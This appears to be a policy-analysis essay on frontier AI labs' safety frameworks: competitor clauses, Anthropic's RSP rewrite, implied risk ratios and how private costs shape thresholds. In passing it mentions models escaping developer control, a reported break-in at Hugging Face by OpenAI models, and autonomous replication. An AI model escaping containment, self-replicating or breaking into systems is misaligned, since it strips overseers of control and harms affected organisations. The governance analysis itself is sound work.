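OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives a short version: "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the framework itself, OpenAI sets four conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm that a rival has done this
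- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove it

The framework is broader than the announcement because it also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it. It's hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm that a rival had done this.

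The clause changes the safeguards OpenAI requires, not the designation. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause, because the baseline risk from other companies' models is one of four things its Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment doesn't cover that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

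Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

The old commitment was less absolute than that description implies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote to the policy. In the first version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would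 then have pressed the US government to regulate.

Williams and Freund conclude that the starting point has moved. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals lagged behind. For future dangers, it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix describes three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
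|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay if necessary for as long as it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
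| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so the promises to delay don't apply to a model that is dangerous only in biology or hacking.

The appendix also doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. The promises are narrower still because of the evidence they require. If four competitors had highly capable models, and Anthropic thought each was 90% likely to have a strong safety argument, the chance that all four did would be only 66%, assuming the four were independent, which is too low to count as strong evidence. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider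 pausing" in other cases, but it did not commit to doing so.

Anthropic must publish extra information if it concludes that AI is imposing a high level of risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report and then inform the board. If marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's own models add, plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

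### How a rival's release moves the cutoff

Let r be the share of the harm that rivals' models would cause anyway. A false negative then adds only (1 − r)H, and the cutoff becomes

p* = 1/(1 + (1 − r)K).

A delay may also send customers to the rival, which raises L. If L grows by a factor of m, then

p* = 1/(1 + (1 − r)K/m).

The table starts from a K of 99.

| What the rival changes | r | m | Harm-to-loss ratio | Cutoff probability (p*) |
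|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Would cause half the harm anyway | 50% | 1 | 49.5 | 2% |
| Takes enough customers to double L | 0 | 2 | 49.5 | 2% |
| Both | 50% | 2 | 24.8 | 3.9% |
| Would cause 90% of the harm anyway | 90% | 1 | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| Takes enough customers to raise L tenfold | 0 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.2% |

(A developer loses the customers even if the danger is real, which also takes something off H. The difference is small at these ratios.)

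Halving the harm that a developer can prevent has the same effect on its cutoff as doubling the cost of delay. An outsider who sees a cutoff move from 1% to 2% therefore can't tell whether the developer has realised that its safeguards would protect fewer people or that it would lose business. A mixture of the two, such as an r of 30% and a 40% rise in L, would also produce 2%. Protecting fewer people is a reason that would persuade anyone who cares about the public, but the loss of business is mostly private, since customers who switch to a rival still get an AI model.

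The size of r depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so r for misuse could be close to 1 once an equally capable model is freely available. But a model that escapes its developer's control does damage on top of whatever rivals' models do, so r is close to 0. OpenAI, for example, couldn't have excused its models' break-in at Hugging Face by pointing to a competitor's lax filters.

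So a developer acting in the public interest might respond to a careless rival by relaxing the filters on its users' requests, but it would have little reason to relax containment or monitoring of its own models. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of safeguard. It applies to a whole capability area, and in cybersecurity OpenAI requires protection against both misuse and misaligned models.

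### The argument against pausing alone

A pause can do more than leave some harm unprevented. It can put a less careful developer in front. Let X be the extra harm that this causes. X arises whether or not the paused model is dangerous, so it adds to L and reduces H by the same amount:

p* = (L + X)/(L + H).

If L is $100 million and H is $9.9 billion, K is 99. An X of $1 billion raises the cutoff from 1% to 11% and lowers the ratio to about 8, which is a bigger effect than that of a rival that would cause 90% of the harm anyway.

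Anthropic relies on this argument and adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research if less careful ones set the pace. This was a forecast, since Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen".

Supporters of the rewrite add that if the leader paused alone, companies close behind would find it easier to hire and raise money, and politicians might dismiss the leader as alarmist. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, and some of the safeguards it required may have been impossible to meet. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the highest standards of security aren't currently possible, so promising to meet them first could have meant pausing for years.

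The best reply to all this is that X depends on how the developer behaves. X is the difference between the harm done with a rival in front and the harm done with this developer in front. If the developer keeps up with careless rivals by matching their speed, with safeguards no better than theirs, X shrinks towards zero. The argument for staying in the race therefore works only for a company that behaves meaningfully better than its rivals.

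Critics also objected that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and some said that people had chosen careers on that basis. Supporters replied that a new kind of policy would inevitably change a lot, and that it was never meant to bring about a unilateral pause.

Another objection is that each developer can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and there is a 5% chance that such models would enable misuse causing $10 billion of harm. Safeguards cost each developer $100 million. If both developers have them, they prevent all the harm, but if only one does, 90% of the harm still happens through the other's model. The table gives the total expected cost to society, including the safeguards.

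| | Second developer has safeguards | Second developer has none |
|---|---|---|
| First developer has safeguards | $200 million | $550 million |
| First developer has none | $550 million | $500 million |

If the second developer has no safeguards, the first would increase the total cost to society by $50 million by adding its own, so even a developer that cared only about the public would not add them. If the second developer has safeguards, the first saves society $350 million by adding its own. The two companies can therefore settle with both using safeguards, at a total cost of $200 million, or with neither using them, at $500 million. In either case, neither company can lower the total by acting alone.

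This is why the change in starting point matters. If two developers begin with strong safeguards and each relaxes them only if the other lags, both will stay at $200 million. If they begin without strong safeguards and each waits for the other to go first, both can stay at $500 million, and each can truthfully cite the other's lack of safeguards as its reason.

OpenAI's clause partly avoids this problem because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival it cites. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of misuse and a rival's stopped 70%, OpenAI could relax to just above 70%, but a rival with the same clause couldn't cite OpenAI to go lower. Two developers with this clause therefore can't keep citing each other until neither has any safeguards. But both could cite a third developer that has none and drop almost all of their own, if they judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully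 increase. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully". If rivals' models already bring $10 billion of expected damage, a 3% increase sounds negligible but adds $300 million.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they consider the collective problem real, and they think it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour. They also note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguards already in place. Their main worries are that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the risk reports, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will draw far less attention than a pause would have. They add that Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for regulation.

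One of their arguments is less convincing. They say that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have been tempted to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The temptation remains under the new policy, because the same claim can still justify a release, although the board and the trust must approve it, which is a real check.

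The collective problem is a good reason to have an escape clause and to use it when a careless rival appears, but a weaker reason to drop the commitment in advance, since the old footnote already covered that case. Supporters of dropping it reply that staff needed realistic targets to plan around in the meantime, but Anthropic could have given its safety teams new targets and still kept a promise to delay.

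### Behaviour that would separate the two readings

A developer that cares about public harm and one that cares about sales should respond to different events.

| Event | If public harm drives the cutoff | If lost sales drive it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival with few customers releases a dangerous model without safeguards | The developer may relax its safeguards against misuse | Little changes |
| A rival with strong safeguards wins many customers | Little changes | The developer relaxes its safeguards |
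| A careless rival adds safeguards and keeps its customers | The developer tightens its safeguards again | Little changes |
| The developer gains a clear lead | It delays if its safeguards aren't ready | It may delay, or it may sell while it has no competition |

In the last row, the leader has no close rival, so r is low and few customers would leave during a delay. Even a company that cared only about profit would find waiting cheaper, so a delay by the leader is only modest evidence of public spirit. Rushing out a dangerous model would be strong evidence against it, because the leader would have no competitor to blame.

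Anthropic held Mythos back for at least nine weeks when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. OpenAI delayed Astra while Anthropic was selling a comparable class of model to everyone, when a company worried about sales would be most inclined to hurry. Both decisions fit the public-interest reading somewhat better, though the delays were short. They don't test the competitor clauses, because neither company cited a rival's weak safeguards to justify its decision.

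Asking everyone to slow down is weaker evidence than slowing down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI models and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An industry-wide slowdown would protect the leader's position, which slowing down alone would erode. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models looks more like slowing down alone. It would be much stronger evidence if it continued after a rival with good safeguards had overtaken the company.

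### Thresholds that every developer shares

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a solution to the problem. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accepts that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. But it also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) becomes relative to people. Those limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold.

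OpenAI proposes shared safety checks because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help judge when a model has reached a threshold.

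If every developer stopped at the same line, rivals would no longer cause the harm anyway, and customers would have nowhere else to go. In the earlier example with an r of 50% and a doubled L, the ratio would rise from about 25 back to 99, and the cutoff would fall from 3.9% to 1%. Outsiders could also interpret a high cutoff more easily, since a developer could no longer explain it by pointing to its competitors. But one capable developer outside the agreement could push r for misuse back towards 1.

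OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on the idea but fair to the current text, which wouldn't clearly stop any particular model. A perplexity score, like other test scores, also wouldn't show how likely a model is to be dangerous.

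Developers that agreed on a threshold among themselves could also choose one that suited them all, which would then reflect the industry's private costs. A law would remove that choice. In a separate policy post, OpenAI says that voluntary commitments aren't enough and asks for mandatory national rules in the United States based on capabilities. It adds that if developers can't meet certain safety standards without slowing down, the standards should come first. American rules would bind OpenAI's domestic rivals, but a careless developer abroad could still give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards.

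## Implied ratios compared across firms and revisions

Each developer currently has its own definitions, tests and safeguards, and the resulting ranges for K are too wide to show that any one developer is more cautious than another. If every developer used the same threshold, outsiders could compare their decisions directly.

None of these companies has published a value for K. The probabilities in the table are assumptions, and each range for K covers every combination of them.

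| Decision | How the developer described the evidence | Assumed probability of danger | Cost of acting | K | Assumption that moves K most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (biology, May 2025) | Could not rule out the threshold | Acted at 29–43%, declined at 1.4–23% | Classifiers, security, refused requests | 1.3 to 70 | What the trial's error margins mean |
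| OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent High (biology, July 2025) | No definitive evidence | Acted at 10–50%, declined at 5–30% | Not published | 1 to 19 | What OpenAI believed about its earlier models |
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos (cyber, April 2026) | Thousands of serious flaws found | Acted at about 95% | $20 million to $1.6 billion in lost profit | At least 0.05 | Whether Anthropic had any real doubt |
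| xAI adds cyber safeguards (June 2026) | Models can already help attackers | Acted at 80–95%, declined at 5–20% | Not published | 0.05 to 19 | Its belief in December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind retests Gemini 3.6 Flash (cyber, July 2026) | Earlier models set off an alert | Tested at 5–20%, declined at 1–20% | Perhaps 1–10% of the cost of full safeguards | 0.05 to 99 | Its belief after the tests |
| Meta treats Muse Spark 1.1 as High (cyber, July 2026) | Could not rule out High | Acted at up to 90%, declined at 1–10% | Not published | 0.11 to 99 | Its belief about version 1.0 |
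| OpenAI restricts work on GPT-6 Astra (cyber, August 2026) | Could not rule out Critical | Acted at 10–50%, declined at 1–5% | $20 million to $70 million in lost sales, plus monitoring | 1 to 99 | Its belief about GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic declares its automated-research threshold met (November 2026) | Expectations of future models | Acted at 50–80%, declined at 20–45% | Extra logging, testing and reports | 0.25 to 4 | Its belief in August |

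The upper limit for ChatGPT agent comes from OpenAI's view of its earlier models. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI saying that one of them, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. A probability of 5% to 30% seems a fair reading of those two statements.

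Every range in the table includes the values from 1.3 to 4, so a single K in that interval would fit all eight decisions. The developers' K values may still differ widely. The table would look the same if OpenAI's K for Astra were 90 and xAI's were 0.1.

### Which decisions are comparable

A difference in K is evidence about two developers' priorities only if they faced similar choices. Both must have been guarding against the same type of harm at about the same severity, because a developer guarding against a pandemic should have a higher K than one guarding against a billion-dollar hack. Their safeguards should be similar in cost and effect, since K depends on both. Their tests should also be similar, because otherwise an outsider's errors in estimating p may differ between the two developers.

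| Pair | Type of harm | Severity | Safeguards | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Same | Probably similar | Similar | Different |
| Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra | Same | Probably similar | Partly similar | Similar |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.1 | Same | Probably similar | Different | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Same | Different | Different | Partly similar |
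| Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's research threshold | Different | Unclear | Different | Different |

No pair clearly meets all four conditions. Mythos and Astra come close, since both found previously unknown flaws in real software and both companies delayed general release. However, OpenAI also paused some internal work, and the Mythos decision gives almost no information about K.

The two biology decisions of 2025 are the best pair to compare among those with both an upper and a lower limit. Both concern help for people with basic training who want to make known weapons, and their ranges, 1.3 to 70 and 1 to 19, overlap almost entirely. They stop overlapping only if Anthropic's trial is read as putting its K at about 400 or more. That reading would mean Anthropic acted at a probability of 0.3%, which is hard to reconcile with what specialists told it, that the model substantially increased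 some risks.

### Why one company's ratio may differ between dangers

Anthropic's K may be lower for automated research than for biology. Its August 2026 decision on the research threshold implies an upper bound on K of between 1.2 and 4, depending on what Anthropic believed. Only the lowest of these bounds fall below the range for Claude Opus 4. Informed readers can disagree about what the evidence supported. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and would probably have rejected the section's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original version.

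The cost of safeguards doesn't explain a lower K by itself. The research threshold has light consequences, and cheap safeguards should make K higher. What matters is how much damage the safeguards prevent for each dollar. The earlier formula for safeguards rearranges to

K = eD/c − 1.

The next table assumes that Anthropic expects the same damage, $2 billion, from each kind of dangerous model. The costs come from earlier examples, and the last two rows use invented figures for the share of damage removed.

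| Danger | Safeguard | Cost (c) | Share of damage removed (e) | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Original classifiers | $237 million | 80% | 5.8 |
| Cyber | Nine-week delay | $176 million | 25% | 1.8 |
| Automated research | Extra logging, testing and reports | $20 million | 2% | 1 |

A company that feared all three dangers equally could therefore have a K almost six times as high in biology as in automated research. With the newer classifiers, at about $8 million, its K in biology would be nearly 200. Differences in safeguards could explain the whole gap, but nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to confirm this.

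Anthropic's later decisions in biology fit this explanation. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and applied protections for both. It already had the classifiers, and extending them to more topics presumably cost much less than building them.

Anthropic also had a less disruptive option than holding back a whole model, which was to block requests in one field. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic had accepted such a delay for Mythos over cyber risks, but this need not mean that it feared hackers more than bioweapons. Most customers can do without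 answers about virology, but a filter that blocked nearly all software requests would ruin the product for many of them.

In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model by about 85%. A classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones can produce this reduction without a change in K, but allowing more borderline requests through the same classifier would imply a lower K for each request. Anthropic both retrained the classifier and narrowed the safety margin around dangerous topics, so an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction came from each change.

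Even the developer is uncertain what share of damage its safeguards remove. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The gap suggests that 80% was optimistic, but it doesn't change the K behind the 2025 decision, which depends on how well Anthropic expected the classifiers to work at the time.

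Anthropic's burden of proof also differs between dangers. In July 2026, it wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having the capability for known weapons, which is precautionary wording. For automated research, it stated that the model does not cross the threshold and is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, as ai.rud.is reports, no longer distinguish between its strongest models. A company that had to rule out the danger with such tests might have to treat every new model as crossing the threshold.

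### Revisions outside the cases

Comparing a developer with itself over time avoids some of these problems if its rules stay the same, but they have often changed. In the table below, a change is "looser" if it would lead the developer to designate fewer models or apply weaker safeguards to the same model, and "stricter" if it would do the opposite. These labels describe changes in the written rules, not in K.

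| Revision | Change | Direction | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reduces four risk levels to two | Unclear | "Low" and "medium" played no part in its decisions |
| | Replaces a maximum risk score for release with a judgement that safeguards are sufficient | Unclear | To clarify how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate |
| | Drops persuasion | Looser | Doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm, and needs solutions across society |
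| | Moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a research list | Looser | Hard to study without classified information, and physical barriers remain |
| | Moves autonomous replication to the research list | Looser | Its account of the threat is not mature enough |
| | Drops two ways for a model to reach its biology levels | Looser | None in the announcement |
| | Measures help for novices against the tools of 2021 | Stricter | Tracks only risks that are new |
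| | Lowers the Critical level in cyber | Stricter | None in the announcement |
| | Raises the Critical level for AI research | Looser | Self-improvement is a distinct risk and needs its own tests |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Turns its replication threshold into a checkpoint | Looser | The capability doesn't call for ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Redefines help with novel weapons | Looser | To match the threat it is concerned about |

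OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The 2025 version has no such score. The change may have made little practical difference, even though a fixed maximum sounds stricter, because OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the safeguards had brought a model's risk down to medium.

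The changes in biology raise the thresholds in some ways and lower them in others. In 2023, a model was High if it helped an expert create any novel threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI regarded this as an early sign of catastrophic threats. It was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon. OpenAI dropped both rules in the 2025 version. But comparing models with the tools of 2021 keeps the threshold from rising each time better AI becomes available. Under a moving baseline, a model that added only a little to its predecessor might never qualify.

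OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber originally required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording requires success against many hardened, critical systems. Astra could hardly have met the old standard, although it might have qualified under the alternative test of novel attacks, which OpenAI left almost unchanged. An outsider comparing Astra's rating with decisions from 2024 could therefore mistake the change in definition for a higher K.

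For AI research, the 2023 version set the Critical level at fully autonomous research. Its example was a model that finds a way to halve the computing power needed for the same result. The current version requires a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Mowshowitz had already argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that the Critical levels seemed too high, since a mistake there could be irreversible.

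Both companies also downgraded autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model that could do this needed ASL-3 safeguards. Since October 2024, that capability has instead prompted further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said the original threshold was provisional while it learned more about the threat, and that it had since concluded this level of capability was too low to need ASL-3. OpenAI made a similar change six months later because it thought the threat wasn't yet understood well enough.

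Anthropic's reason implies a lower estimate of harm, and so a lower K. If the safeguards cost $200 million and Anthropic cut its estimate of the damage they would prevent from $2 billion to $100 million, K would fall from 9 to below zero. No probability of danger would then justify the safeguards, although a few million dollars of extra testing could still be worthwhile. OpenAI's reason doesn't imply a lower estimate of harm, since a company that doesn't understand a threat has, if anything, less basis for dismissing it. Records of how close each company's models were to the old levels would help show whether either change was made for convenience.

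In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its fixed safety buffer. The original policy called for a sixfold gap in effective compute between a tested model and the threshold, or about six months of progress at the 35-fold annual growth Anthropic had estimated. Anthropic said the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the sixfold figure, but a poor reason to have no fixed buffer at all.

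The May 2026 revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which had covered models that significantly help people create and use them. It now covers only models that can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a weakening, because a model that helps in any other way no longer meets the threshold. He also objects that the system card for that model, published two days after the change took effect, described it as a clarification. The policy itself calls it a revision, which is more accurate. Whether the change is justified depends on whether such teams fail mainly for lack of specialists. If they more often fail at production or testing, the new threshold excludes models that could do great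 harm. The change has had little practical effect so far, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the extra protections anyway.

### What ratings of safety frameworks measure

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. For each criterion, the team recorded a score, the supporting quotations and its reasoning.

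Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without inventing new methods. The team also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, which is consistent with several of the revisions above. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the newer frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

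In its December 2025 survey of the same twelve companies, METR recorded which elements each policy contained, with quotations, but gave no scores. Nine policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Four of the five developers compared here had policies with every element METR looked for. The fifth, xAI, had no conditions for halting development, no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and no schedule for tests.

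Neither exercise measures K. Suppose one developer publishes a rule that it will designate models at a 50% chance of danger, appoints a risk officer and pays for outside audits. Another publishes two vague pages but in practice restricts any model with a 1% chance of danger. The first developer would score far higher, although its K is 1 and the second's is 99. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Such a score misses conduct like Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which the company's table of thresholds did not require.

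A better framework can nevertheless make K easier to estimate. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets a limit implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders find this limit hard to scrutinise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. A published limit, such as a 1% annual chance of a disaster that kills thousands, would reveal the residual risk a company accepts. To narrow the range for K, the company would also have to publish the probability of danger it assigned to a model when deciding whether to act.

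## Whether outsiders can detect a threshold set for private interests

An outsider who knew a developer's K exactly still wouldn't know whose costs went into it. K is a social ratio if H and L include the costs to everyone, and a private ratio if they include only the costs to the developer. A developer that follows its private ratio will set the wrong threshold for society unless the two ratios match.

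### How private costs move the cutoff

Let a be the share of H that the developer bears, and b the share of L. A false negative then costs the developer aH and a false positive costs it bL, so

private ratio = aH/(bL) = (a/b)K

and the private cutoff is 1/(1 + (a/b)K).

Suppose the social ratio is 999, so society would want a designation at a probability of 0.1%. A developer that bears 1% of the harm and 10% of the loss has a private ratio of about 100, so it waits until the probability reaches about 1%. Between 0.1% and about 1%, the developer leaves the model unrestricted even though society would want it restricted.

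| Share of harm (a) | Share of loss (b) | Private ratio | Private cutoff | Compared with society's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4,995 | 0.02% | Too strict |
| 10% | 10% | 999 | 0.1% | The same |
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 1% | Too lax |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 9% | Too lax |
| 1% | 200% | 5 | 17% | Too lax |

The threshold is too lax when the developer bears a smaller share of the harm than of the loss, and too strict when it bears a larger share of the harm. A developer that bears very little of the harm can still choose correctly if it bears an equally small share of the loss.

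The developer's share of H is usually smaller than its share of the damage, because H is net of the safeguards' cost, which the developer pays. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and prevent $1 billion of expected damage. A developer that would bear a tenth of the damage spends $100 million to save itself $100 million, so its a is zero and it has no private reason to add the safeguards, however probable the danger is.

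### How much of the harm a developer bears

A company can't pay victims more than it owns. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. Its shareholders could also lose the value of the company itself, which investors put at about $965 billion in May. Those two figures set rough ceilings on a:

| Event | Assumed damage | Ceiling on a from cash | Ceiling on a from the company's whole value |
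|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's minimum | $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's severe harm | $200 billion | 66% | 100% |
| Comparable to COVID-19 | $10 trillion | 1.3% | 9.7% |

The true shares are probably much lower, because the ceilings assume that victims always win full compensation. If they could prove the model's role in only one disaster in ten, the expected share from lawsuits would be a tenth of the figure in the table.

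Changes in the law could raise *a*. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. That would make developers more likely to pay, but wouldn't raise the limit on how much they could pay. A proposal published by Lawfare addresses that limit by making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't afford. The developer at fault could still lose no more than it owns, but its rivals would have a reason to watch it closely.

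Insurance can raise or lower *a*. If the premium is the same however dangerous the model is, the developer bears less of the harm because the insurer pays. If the premium rises with the danger, the developer pays for the risk in advance. Neither effect is likely to be large for the worst events. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses, modelled on the nuclear one. A backstop that charged every developer a flat fee would lower *a*, because a more dangerous model would cost its developer nothing extra.

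Reputation can have the opposite effect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists liability, regulatory costs and damage to customer trust among the possible results of a severe incident. If a $1 billion accident reduced a company's value by $50 billion, mostly because customers moved to rivals, the company would lose 50 times as much as the victims did.

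The same developer could therefore be too cautious about small accidents that make headlines and too lax about pandemics. Its finances also affect its caution. A firm that could lose decades of future profit in one accident may take more care than society needs, while one running out of money may cut safety spending to survive.

### How much of the loss a developer bears

Most of the value of a new technology goes to the people who use it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If the same share applies to AI, everyone else would lose far more from a needless restriction than the developer would, and b is tiny.

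But that reasoning assumes customers go without a model. If they switch to a rival's model of similar quality, the lost sale is almost entirely a private loss for the developer.

The table starts from $176 million in lost profit, the middle estimate for Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos. If that profit is 2.2% of the withheld model's social value, the share Nordhaus estimated for innovators, the full social value during the delay would be $8 billion.

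| Share of that value that customers go without | Social loss | b | Threshold if a is 1% | Threshold if a is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 billion | 2.2% | Too lax | Too strict |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | 22% | Too lax | Too lax |
| 1% | $80 million | 220% | Too lax | Too lax |

Nordhaus's figure is an average across half a century of very different inventions, and AI developers may keep a larger or smaller share. Developers also pay the whole cost of safeguards, which raises b. Adding $100 million of safeguards to the top row would bring it to 3.4%.

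So theory alone can't show whether developers' thresholds are too lax or too strict. A developer with no close rival and much to lose could easily set its threshold too strictly. Close competition pushes developers towards laxer thresholds, and Anthropic evidently sees lost sales as a serious cost. According to EconoTimes, it warned investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that pressure from public shareholders to beat competitors could increasingly clash with the company's safety commitments.

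### Four ways to look for a private threshold

| Test | Data it needs | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the implied ratio with an independent estimate of the social ratio | The developer's probabilities, and outside estimates of H and L | Wide guesses at both |
| Check whether the cutoff moves with launches, rivals' sales, liability or a share offering | Dated decisions with a probability for each, and dated business events | Dates, but few probabilities |
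| See how many narrowly approved models turn out to be dangerous | A list of close calls, and better tests afterwards | Neither, for most models |
| Compare decisions on similar harms where only private costs differ | Matched pairs of decisions | No clean pair |

Dividing a developer's implied ratio by an independent estimate of the social ratio gives a/b. Suppose outside experts put the social ratio for a cyber threshold at 50 to 5,000. The implied range for OpenAI's August decision on GPT-6 Astra was 1 to 99, so a/b could be anything from 0.0002 to 2. At the low end, OpenAI would have ignored almost all the harm to others, and at the high end, it would have been twice as cautious as society needs. The comparison would be useful if both ranges were much narrower. With an implied ratio of 5 to 10 and a social ratio of 500 to 1,000, a/b would be between 0.005 and 0.02, and the threshold would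 clearly be too lax.

Insurers could supply part of the outside estimate. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory liability insurance because insurers would then stake their own capital on their risk assessments. If an insurer charged $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover and didn't expect to lose money, it would have to think a full claim was at most 2% likely in a year. But outsiders couldn't tell from the price of a policy capped at $1 billion how likely the insurer thinks a $10 trillion pandemic is.

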